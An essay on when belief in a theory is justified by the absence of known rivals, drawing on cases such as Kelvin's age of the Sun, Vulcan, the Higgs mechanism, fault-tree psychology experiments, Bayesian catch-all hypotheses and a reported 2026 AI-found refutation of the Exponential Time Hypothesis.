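Novick and Scholl object that biologists in general never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that it explained the facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that nobody had shown any of its elements to be real. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin's friends were unenthusiastic about an early draft, and he called it "horridly speculative". He published it as a provisional hypothesis, but wrote privately that he felt sure it would one day reappear if it failed now.

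Novick and Scholl argue that biologists were following a stricter rule than inference to the best explanation. Before believing in a cause, they wanted evidence, independent of how much it would explain, that it exists and can produce the effect. Twentieth-century geneticists eventually provided such evidence by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids. Biologists never had such evidence for gemmules, so they were justified in pursuing the idea but not in believing it. This is a good defence of the biologists, but it does not help anyone who believes a theory mainly because it has no rival, as Darwin did in private.

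Mizrahi has a different objection, that someone had conceived of the alternative. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865, three years before Darwin published pangenesis, but few biologists noticed until 1900. Stanford replies that what matters is whether the scientific community considered an idea. That seems right for the no-alternatives argument. A biologist who said in 1890 that nobody had found anything like modern genetics would have been wrong, and the mistake would have shown how poorly biologists had searched.

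### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

Darwin's theory of evolution required a great deal of time. In the *Origin of Species* he estimated that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old. The historian Frank James recounts that in 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Earth could not be that old. One of his arguments concerned the Sun, which must have been shining for as long as there has been life.

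Kelvin went through the possible sources of the Sun's heat. Even the most energetic chemical reaction known could have supplied it for only about 3,000 years. Meteors falling into the Sun could heat it, but a large enough supply would have to circle so close to the surface that it would slow passing comets, and astronomers saw no such slowing. That left the heat the Sun had acquired when it formed. Matter that falls together under gravity heats up, so the Sun could have started out extremely hot and been cooling ever since.

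Kelvin estimated that the Sun had started with at least 10 million years' worth of heat at its present rate of output, and perhaps 50 or 100 million. *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* concluded that the Sun had most probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and that it was "almost certain" to have done so for less than 500 million. Kelvin added that people could not count on its light for many million years longer unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He made this exception only for the future, but it applied equally to the past, because an unknown source could have been heating the Sun all along.

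Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in 1854 that the Sun is still slowly shrinking, which releases heat. Physicists accepted this contraction theory for more than forty years, although it allowed the Sun an age of only about 20 million years. Croll wrote in *Probable Origin and Age of the Sun* (1877) that few geologists would agree to fit the whole history of the layered rocks into so short a time. The geologists' own dates were rough, but they were right that something was missing. After the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, physicists realised that atoms contain far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. By the end of the 1930s they had worked out that the Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, although Kelvin had been almost certain that its age was under 500 million years.

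Kelvin had searched seriously, and he was right to reject chemical burning and meteors. But with the physics of 1862 he had almost no chance of thinking of nuclear fusion, so his failure to find another source was very weak evidence that none existed. The geologists' objections should also have worried the physicists more than they did, because a no-alternatives argument depends on the default explanation fitting the evidence.

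This case is also a problem for the biologists' rule. Gravity exists and can heat a star; contraction heats young stars before fusion begins. Kelvin went wrong at the next step, when he inferred that a real cause was responsible for everything he wanted to explain. Novick and Scholl allow scientists to use explanatory reasoning at that step, where they can still go wrong because of an unconceived alternative.

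### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same argument twice, and was right the first time. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Some wondered whether the law failed so far from the Sun. Le Verrier assumed instead that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 he calculated where it had to be. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position on the night the letter arrived.

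Mercury posed a similar problem. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, so the point where the planet comes nearest to the Sun shifts over time. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier reported that about 38 arcseconds per century were left over (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Later astronomers put the figure at 43. Le Verrier suggested that one or more unseen bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a doctor and amateur astronomer, then reported that he had seen a dark spot crossing the Sun. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses. A few thought they had seen it, but nobody confirmed a sighting.

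Albert Einstein solved the problem in 1915 with general relativity. In Newton's theory, a single planet circling the Sun would retrace the same ellipse forever. In Einstein's, the Sun's mass curves space and time, and as a result the ellipse turns a little on every orbit, by an angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the average of the planet's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, which adds up to the missing 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. The theory had no number that Einstein could adjust to get the right answer. The effect is tiny for a planet as distant as Uranus, so Le Verrier had been safe in relying on Newton there.

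Neptune was a very strong precedent for Vulcan, because Le Verrier was applying the same law, by the same method, to the same kind of anomaly. According to the meta-inductive argument, a success like that is a reason for confidence, but here it led him to the wrong conclusion. In hindsight, the cases differed because Mercury moves where the Sun's gravity is much stronger. Astronomers did consider that Newton's law might be slightly off. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing its exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which would account for Mercury's motion but conflicted with the Moon's. So the general idea of an alternative was available for decades before anybody had a version that worked.

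The discovery of Neptune gave astronomers a good reason to look for Vulcan. They could test the hypothesis with a telescope, and their failure to find the planet was evidence against it, since a body big enough to disturb Mercury's orbit should have been visible. Anyone who simply believed in Vulcan because nothing else explained Mercury's orbit would have found it much harder to learn that the planet was not there.

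### The Higgs mechanism

The inference was more successful for the Higgs mechanism. In July 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found a new particle of the kind they were looking for. The caution about specific versions that Dawid and colleagues describe was justified. Many physicists had hoped for versions with several Higgs particles or a family of supersymmetric particles, but the measurements so far agree with the simplest version, which has only one Higgs particle.

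Physicists also had a stronger reason for confidence than the lack of a rival. Without the Higgs particle or something in its place, the standard model gave probabilities greater than one for certain collisions, at energies roughly within the new collider's reach. Something new therefore had to appear at about those energies. It did not have to be a Higgs particle, and in the 2000s some theorists worked out "Higgsless" models that would have avoided these impossible probabilities in another way. But the requirement greatly limited what an alternative could be and at what energies it could appear. Kelvin had no comparable constraint, because no principle he knew of limited how much energy matter might contain.

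It also helped that physicists put their confidence in a broad principle. Kelvin was also right in broad terms, since the Sun does draw on a limited store of energy and will eventually run out. But he was wrong about the source of that energy, and therefore about the dates, which were what he and Darwin's supporters cared about.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen's bad lot objection, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), is that even scientists who rank their hypotheses perfectly can trust the top-ranked one only if they already believe that the truth is probably on the list. He also argued that there are probably many unformulated theories that would explain the evidence just as well. Most of these must be false, and if we have no reason to think ours is an exception, it is probably false too.

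In *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that this objection undermines itself. People who make it grant that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably. But scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, as Kelvin used the laws of energy to compare sources of heat, and the rankings would be unreliable if those theories were badly wrong. Scientists once chose those theories as the best of some list too, so anyone who grants reliable ranking must accept that scientists have often had the truth on their lists. Lipton also pointed out that a scientist can compare a hypothesis with its denial, and that list cannot be a bad lot because one of the two must be true.

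Lipton's first point shows that scientists cannot always have been choosing from bad lots, but it doesn't rule out a bad lot in a particular case. Kelvin's background theory was sound and he ranked his candidates correctly, but the true explanation wasn't among them. Lipton's second point only adds "something else" to the list, and Kelvin had no way to judge how well unknown sources might explain sunlight.

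Jonah Schupbach answered differently in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (2014). He argued that the objection isn't specific to inference to the best explanation, since no form of inference guarantees that the right hypotheses are being considered. Bayes' rule has the same limitation. If you divide all your probability among wrong hypotheses, more evidence will usually just make you confident in one of them. Schupbach seems right that this is no flaw in the rule, but anyone who uses it still has to show that their list of hypotheses is good. People who believe a default because they know of no alternative have to show this too, because the quality of their list is what is in dispute.

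### Does it help that many people have searched for a long time?

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* (2017), proposes a way to judge how good the list is. A rival here is a serious theory that the current evidence supports as well as the accepted one. Take some class of theories, and let p be the fraction of them that have no rival. Among those that do have one, let s be the fraction for which somebody has found it. Dellsén calls these plausibility and sensitivity. If nobody has found a rival to a theory in the class, the probability that it has none is

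1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

This uses the same idea as the theorem of Dawid and colleagues, but it concerns only whether a rival exists, not how many there are. In Dellsén's example, 20% of theories have no rival, and scientists find 90% of the rivals that exist. A theory without a known rival then has a 71% chance of having none. If scientists found only half of the rivals, the chance would be 33%. If they found 5%, which may be more than physicists found in 1862, the chance would be 21%, barely above the initial 20%.

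Sensitivity is hard to measure, so Dellsén suggests four signs of it: how easily people can form ideas about the subject, how open scientists are to unorthodox ideas, how many capable scientists work on it and how long the theory has been around. Modern theories do well on the last two. Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed in 1818 that light is a wave in a material medium, the ether, and James Clerk Maxwell offered a rival account of the medium in 1855. The photon theory of light, which dates from 1905, has lasted for more than a century, during which physics has grown enormously. (Dellsén cites estimates that the number of physics papers doubles every 10 to 15 years.) The theories of heredity in Stanford's main case appeared and were abandoned within about three decades, in a field with very few specialists, while biologists have accepted Mendelian genetics in one form or another for over a century.

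Dellsén concludes that Stanford's examples tell us little about theories like these. That seems right for genetics, because thousands of biologists now manipulate genes directly and would probably have noticed a deep mistake. Dellsén assumes only that scientists have not become more dogmatic, and cites a survey in which about 90% of scientists agreed that they should consider ideas that contradict their own work. The survey is better evidence of scientists' ideals than of their habits. Stanford has since argued that peer review, professional careers and very large projects have made science more conservative, which is close to Oriti's complaint about physics.

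The length of time a theory has gone without a rival is also a less reliable sign than it seems. Newton's theory of gravity, which Dellsén names as an obvious exception, lasted for over two centuries in a large scientific community. Physicists kept the contraction theory of the Sun for more than forty years, longer than Fresnel's theory went without Maxwell's rival. The alternatives to Newton's theory and the contraction theory depended on physics that nobody had yet discovered. Before the discovery of radioactivity, another ten years of thinking about the Sun added very little to the chance of finding the right answer. It would make more sense to count the years since scientists last acquired important new tools or ideas. A theory that still has no rival after such a change has passed a much harder test than one that has gone unrivalled for just as long without such a change.

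Dellsén replies that we should expect some theories to fail even where sensitivity is high, and that exceptions like Newton's theory are rare. We would have to count such exceptions to know whether they are rare.

### Why famous failures do not give a rate

A list of overthrown theories shows that the only known explanation can be wrong, but it is little help in estimating how often. Kelvin's Sun, Vulcan, Neptune and the Higgs mechanism give two failures and two successes, but this doesn't imply a 50% failure rate, because people retell these stories for the way they ended. Mizrahi likewise objects that Stanford picked his eight histories to make a point, so not every theory was equally likely to be included. Mizrahi also argues that several accounts of electricity were in circulation at once, so the electricity example may not even be a case in which scientists knew of only one explanation.

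Counting theories can also mislead through the "turnover fallacy", which *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* mentions. Suppose nine out of ten fields found the right theory early and kept it, while the tenth has gone through twenty wrong theories and now holds a twenty-first. Scientists would then have discarded 20 of the 30 theories they ever accepted, even though nine out of ten accepted theories were correct for most of that time.

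For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then randomly selected 40 of the 1,046 entries found. Scientists still accept 32 of the things these entries describe, such as electrons and enzymes. They have abandoned three, including the ether, and still debate five, including superstrings.

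This sampling is better than choosing examples by hand, but it doesn't show how often the only known explanation fails. Dictionaries of science mostly explain terms scientists use now, so forgotten theories are less likely to appear in them. Many of the entries are also fairly new, so there has been little time to find them wrong. And the sample includes things like atoms and ions whether or not anyone ever believed in them for lack of an alternative. Mizrahi also cites the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, who found that the theories on the best-known list of failures were all abandoned over a century ago, when scientists had done only about 5% of all scientific work to date. That is a good reason to be cautious about old examples. But most scientific papers don't propose a fundamental theory, so the growth in papers overstates how much evidence we have about such theories.

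A useful sample would have to start from what people believed at the time. A historian could draw textbooks and review articles at random from each decade between, say, 1800 and 1950 and note every explanation for which the authors said they knew of no alternative. A second person, who didn't know what later happened to each explanation, could record how many scientists had looked for alternatives, for how long and with what tools. A third could find out what had become of each explanation fifty years later. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as wrong. Physicists have given up Fresnel's ether, for instance, but still use many of his equations.

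The share of explanations that scientists had replaced would be a base rate, and comparing groups would show whether Dellsén's signs work. Dawid accepts that we have to judge how far to trust arguments of this kind by their record, and says it would be irrational not to rely on one that had succeeded every time for many generations. The study would have to be fairly large. If small communities were wrong 30% of the time and large ones 10%, a historian would need about 60 cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

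## How much probability belongs to ideas nobody has had yet?

Until historians count such cases, anyone who relies on a default has to judge how likely it is that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this hypothesis the catch-all. Its probability and those of the known options must add up to one, so people who give the catch-all too little give the known options too much in total. If the default is the only known option, it gets all of the excess.

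### Why a car won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had seven: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. Both groups estimated how many starting failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

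People who saw the whole tree attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems" and a combined 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. When the experimenters removed those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 47% to cover their causes, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that people could still see, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%. Another version left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems instead, and "all other problems" rose to 23% when it should have reached 61%.

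People also failed to notice the gaps when asked about them directly. They rated a tree with half of the causes missing about as complete as the whole one, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and describe them as about as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics raised "all other problems" by roughly half of the necessary amount and the laypeople by less than a third. Still, a mechanic who has seen thousands of cars should not have needed the list.

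Doctors also give too little probability to diagnoses that aren't named for them. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the longer list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

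The wording can also affect what people do. The same researchers asked medical students whether they would order a head scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. The share who said yes was 20% when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% when it also mentioned four other causes, most of them more serious.

### What explains the effect?

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is then

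s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description generally has less support than the combined support of its parts when somebody lists them. Suppose the default has a support of 3 and "something else" has 1, so people give the default a probability of 75%. If someone then names three specific alternatives, each with a support of 1, the default drops to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

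One reason is that a list reminds people of things they had forgotten, and another is that it draws attention to things they already knew. Redelmeier and colleagues found the second effect when they asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The physicians can hardly have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, but the four averages added up to 164%. Medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, and their answers added up to 99%. So people don't simply overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about, as long as the alternative is equally clear.

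Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the original result. They found that the main cause was how easily people could think of the missing problems. Ambiguity about which branch a problem belongs to added to the effect. The third explanation, that people trusted the tree because they assumed a competent person had drawn it up, accounted for none of the shortfall. People may also start by dividing the probability evenly between the branches they see and then adjust too little, which would make every answer depend on how someone drew the tree. In line with this, Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two.

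These experiments show that people's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is right. A longer list doesn't necessarily give better estimates. In the heart attack study, each group of physicians overestimated the outcome it was asked about, compared with the published frequencies. Someone could make the default look weak just by naming twenty far-fetched alternatives. We also can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount to the catch-all, because Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that judged probabilities sometimes add up to too little instead of too much.

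Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. This helps a doctor who has forgotten about appendicitis, but it is much less useful for unconceived alternatives, because nobody can list them. Kelvin could have divided "unknown sources of heat" into unknown chemical reactions, unknown forces and unknown properties of matter, but he still would not have known how likely each was.

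### "Something else" makes no definite predictions

To set this probability with Bayes' rule, one has to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, which statisticians call the hypothesis's likelihood. The catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood, because it covers every theory that nobody has proposed, and those theories predict different things.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) show how much this matters with an example in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. She thinks a dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five strips come out positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses and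 considered no others, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would almost never produce this result, so she ought to wonder whether there is another explanation.

Suppose she had given each hypothesis 45% and kept 10% for "something else". She would then need to know how likely five positive strips are if something else is going on. If she says one in 10,000, "something else" ends up with a probability of 6%. If she says one in 1,000, it ends up with 41%, and if she says one in ten, with 99%. She has no good way to choose among these likelihoods.

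The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this likelihood "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. The statistician George Barnard made a similar objection in remarks republished as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to one, and Barnard thought we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

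Both recommended comparing known hypotheses with each other instead. Dividing the probability of one hypothesis by that of another cancels out everything to do with the catch-all. The inspector can say that a careless kitchen is about three million times as probable as a careful one, whatever other explanations there might be. But this only ranks the hypotheses she has, and the most probable of them may still be improbable. When the default is the only hypothesis, no comparison is possible.

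Salmon still considered it illegitimate to ignore the catch-all, and gave an example from the nineteenth-century debate over whether light consists of waves or particles. David Brewster had discovered that certain gases block light of very precise wavelengths but let through light of almost the same wavelength. He admitted that the wave theory was extremely successful, but he could not see how waves would do this, and nobody could explain it with particles either. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The explanation came with the new physics of the twentieth century. This suggests a rough rule that the catch-all deserves more probability than before when every known option makes the evidence very improbable, even if we have no precise likelihood to work with.

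### Making room for a new hypothesis

The inspector now thinks of a third possibility, that the strips were contaminated and would have come out positive on anything. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning she cannot give this idea any probability, because she had already divided all of it between the two kinds of kitchen, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should keep a catch-all alongside seriously proposed hypotheses. His main rule, which *Vindication* restates in reply to a critic, is that a seriously proposed hypothesis must start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted. Shimony admitted that "seriously proposed" is vague, and favoured reading it broadly, so that a proposal need not come from someone with the right credentials. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn,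 he did not want to put a number on the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman later described the catch-all as a reserve of probability, from which one can "shave off" some for each new theory without changing the probabilities of the old ones.

If the reserve has a definite size, the method is easy to apply. From her reserve of 10%, the inspector might give 2% to the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated and keep 8% for anything else. Contaminated strips would be certain to give five positives, so after the test this hypothesis is 139 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Earman worried that later theories would start with less and less probability. If each new theory took half of what remained of the 10%, the tenth would start at about 0.01%, even if it was the best of them.

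Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the size of the reserve open. In their "open-minded Bayesianism", the inspector normally assumes that one of her listed hypotheses is right. When she thinks of a new one, she gives it a prior as if it had been on the list all along. She scales down the priors of the old hypotheses, keeping the ratio between them, and then applies Bayes' rule to the evidence she already has. If all three hypotheses get equal priors, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

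| Method | Prior for contaminated strips | Compared with a careless kitchen, after the test | Probability that the strips are contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian reasoning | 0 | Ruled out | 0 |
| Fixed reserve of 10% | 2% | 139 times as probable | Between 20% and 99%, depending on the likelihood of the remaining catch-all |
| Open-minded Bayesianism | One third, if one of the three is right | 3,125 times as probable | 99.97%, if one of the three is right |

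The difference between 139 and 3,125 comes entirely from the priors. The last column matters more for a no-alternatives argument. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method can guide belief only on the supposition that the truth is already on the list. This is more honest than making up a number, but someone deciding whether to believe the only available theory needs to know whether that supposition is true.

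Counting old evidence in favor of new hypotheses also carries a risk. After any set of results, someone can invent a hypothesis that makes those results certain, and if the next result refutes it, they can invent another. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that an endless supply of such false hypotheses can keep an open-minded Bayesian from ever settling on the true hypothesis, even when it is already under consideration. They restore the guarantee of convergence to the truth by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no advantage from evidence that predates them.

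In the restaurant example, this would mean that the five positive strips don't count in favour of contamination. If contamination starts at 2% and a careless kitchen has nearly all the remaining probability, three more positive strips would raise contamination to about 72%. The rule is a sensible precaution against explanations made up to fit the data, but it seems too strict in general. Under it, Einstein's theory would have received no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had measured the discrepancy decades earlier.

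### Counting the ideas that only one person had

None of these methods determines how large the reserve should be. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method that might measure it, which Good published in 1953. Biologists can use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't caught before. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught.

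Suppose 40 people search independently for a way to solve some problem, and each reports one approach. Some approaches come up many times, and six come up only once. The chance that the next search will produce a new approach is then roughly 6/40, or 15%. This is because, if you shuffle the 40 reports and read them one by one, the last report is new only if nobody else named the same approach, and that is true of six of the 40. With so few reports, the estimate could easily be off by 6 percentage points or more.

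If all 40 people report the same approach, the estimate is zero, but there may still be others to find. If 7% of searches would find a different approach, 40 searches would still all miss about 5% of the time. So even under ideal conditions, 40 failures can't rule out that 7% of searches would find an alternative.

Conditions are rarely ideal, because searchers often talk to each other and learn from the same teachers. Suppose that three of the six people with a unique idea each mention it to a colleague, who then reports it instead of a more common approach. Only three approaches now appear exactly once, so the estimate falls from 15% to 7.5%, although nobody has explored any further. Shared assumptions distort the estimate even more. If Kelvin had asked 40 physicists in 1862 where the Sun's heat came from, they might all have named gravity, meteors or chemical burning, with each answer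 given several times. The estimate would then have been zero, even though nobody had thought of nuclear fusion.

In that case the formula would have correctly predicted that a forty-first physicist with the same training would say nothing new. It would be a mistake to treat that prediction as the probability that the truth was already on the list. A 15% chance of hearing a new idea can also overstate the chance that the default is false, because most new ideas are wrong. A better test would be to ask people with different training. If four out of ten outsiders named approaches that none of the original 40 had mentioned, the 15% would clearly reflect the habits of one community rather than the range of possible answers.

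### When the unknown includes the consequences

A small catch-all can matter a great deal to a decision if the possibilities in it are important enough. In a 2025 series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni applies this to people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. They have to compare the total consequences of their actions, but they have never thought of many of the possible consequences and have only a vague idea of others. DiGiovanni argues that they therefore have no basis for a precise estimate and should use a range of estimates instead. If the range includes both good and bad totals, they should suspend judgment about whether the action is better than doing something else.

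Suppose the consequences you can think of add up to a benefit of 10 units. If you can say only that the expected value of the others lies between −50 and +50, the total lies between −40 and +60, and you can't say whether the action does more good than harm. DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown benefits and harms are equally likely and so cancel out, leaving 10, because not knowing what the consequences are is no reason to think they balance. The ideas people have had are also not a random sample of all ideas, as the fault-tree experiments show on a small scale.

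Another reply is that we have to choose anyway, so a best guess is better than none. Like Lifland's defence of forecasting, this argument doesn't make the guess well founded. One could also check how often newly discovered consequences have reversed earlier judgments. That would be evidence if the past cases were similar enough, but we can't yet check any judgment about effects thousands of years from now.

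DiGiovanni's argument seems strongest for goals of this enormous scope. Engineers judging whether a bridge will hold can also overlook things, but they have a record of many past bridges and which ones fell down. They can use it to estimate how often unforeseen problems bring down bridges, even though they can't say what the next such problem will be.

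## What happened when AI searched for answers mathematicians had not found?

Since 2026, mathematicians have had a record of failed searches to learn from. Many had believed certain conjectures partly because long searches had turned up no counterexample or no faster method. Then, within a few months, AI systems searched much of the same ground with far more power. These repeat searches give evidence of how likely the earlier ones were to find what they were looking for, which people in most fields can only guess.

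Mathematics is also an unusually clear-cut case. If the default is the claim that no method is faster than the known ones, it is true unless a faster method exists, and finding one refutes it. How much a failed search supports the claim depends only on how likely the search was to find a faster method if one exists.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if it puts at least one of the three in its named position. Trying all 2^n settings always gives the answer, but while 10 switches have only about a thousand settings, 300 switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

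A method counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Problems with a fast method make up the class P, and problems whose solutions are fast to check make up the class NP. In the 1970s computer scientists showed that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT has no fast method, and so that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

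In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the claim that, for some number c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists of rules. A method that took 2^√n steps would not be fast, but it would refute ETH. A strong version, SETH, is roughly that as the rules get longer, no method does much better than trying every setting.

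The history of 3-SAT algorithms seemed to support ETH. In 1985 the best method took about 1.62^n steps. Computer scientists had reduced this to 1.334^n by 1999 and 1.308^n by 2011. In August 2026 the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* still listed a record of about 1.307^n. In *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) told students that after more than 50 years of effort the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, so it was reasonable to conjecture that the problem really is that hard.

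Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, noted that three kinds of method all hit the same limit as the rules get longer, which had led others to conjecture that no method could beat it. But Vyas and Williams beat it for randomly generated rules, which was some evidence that the limit came from the methods rather than the problem.

In about 2024, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing ETH. He published them on the blog in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". The other was just his opinion. He found it a more compelling reason to believe P ≠ NP that a fast method for 3-SAT would solve every other problem in NP too. He wanted a similar theorem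 supporting ETH but doubted that there could be one.

### What computer scientists built on it

Computer scientists have few tools for proving outright that a problem takes a long time to solve. Fortnow argued in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that they therefore have to rely on assumptions like SETH. That argument supports using SETH as the best available tool, and Fortnow said that nobody could be completely confident it was true. He added that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. His prediction held for ten years, but it was about computer scientists and was only weak evidence of whether a faster algorithm existed.

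Researchers used ETH and SETH to derive the difficulty of many other problems. One is finding k people in a group of n who all know one another. Checking every set of k people takes about n^k steps, and ETH implies that no method does fundamentally better. Another is computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another. The standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and SETH implies that no method can do it in n^1.99. Fortnow wrote his post in reply to Moshe Vardi, the editor of a computer science magazine, who had complained that the press was reporting the edit distance result as a proof that nobody could do better.

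### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. Anthropic followed with its own algorithm. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, very roughly a hundred books' worth of text. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

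Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. Under ETH, the exponent would always be at least a fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction shrinks as n grows. If we ignore C and take logarithms to base 2, it is 0.5 when n is 2^256 and about 0.06 when n is 2^65,536, and it eventually falls below any c one could name.

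Experts had missed the idea, but they could follow it once they had it. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. But Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler one.

Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true even though the hypotheses are false. Perhaps no method computes edit distance in n^1.99 steps. But anyone who believed this because of SETH now has only the fact that people looked for a faster method and didn't find one. The new algorithm also doesn't help with many other problems in NP. To use it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, you would have to translate the cities into switches,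 and this takes so many switches that you lose the speedup.

P versus NP remains open, but the refutation of ETH should make people slightly less sure that P ≠ NP, because ETH implies P ≠ NP. Suppose you had given ETH a probability of 80% and P ≠ NP a probability of 97%. That left 17% for "ETH is false but P ≠ NP" and 3% for "P = NP". The refutation leaves only those two possibilities, so the probability of P ≠ NP drops to 17/20, or 85%. If you had given ETH only 50%, the probability of P ≠ NP would drop only to 94%.

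### Faster only at absurd sizes

None of this helps solve 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculates from the paper's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with the best bound stops trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules, in the picture above). On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical programs already use.

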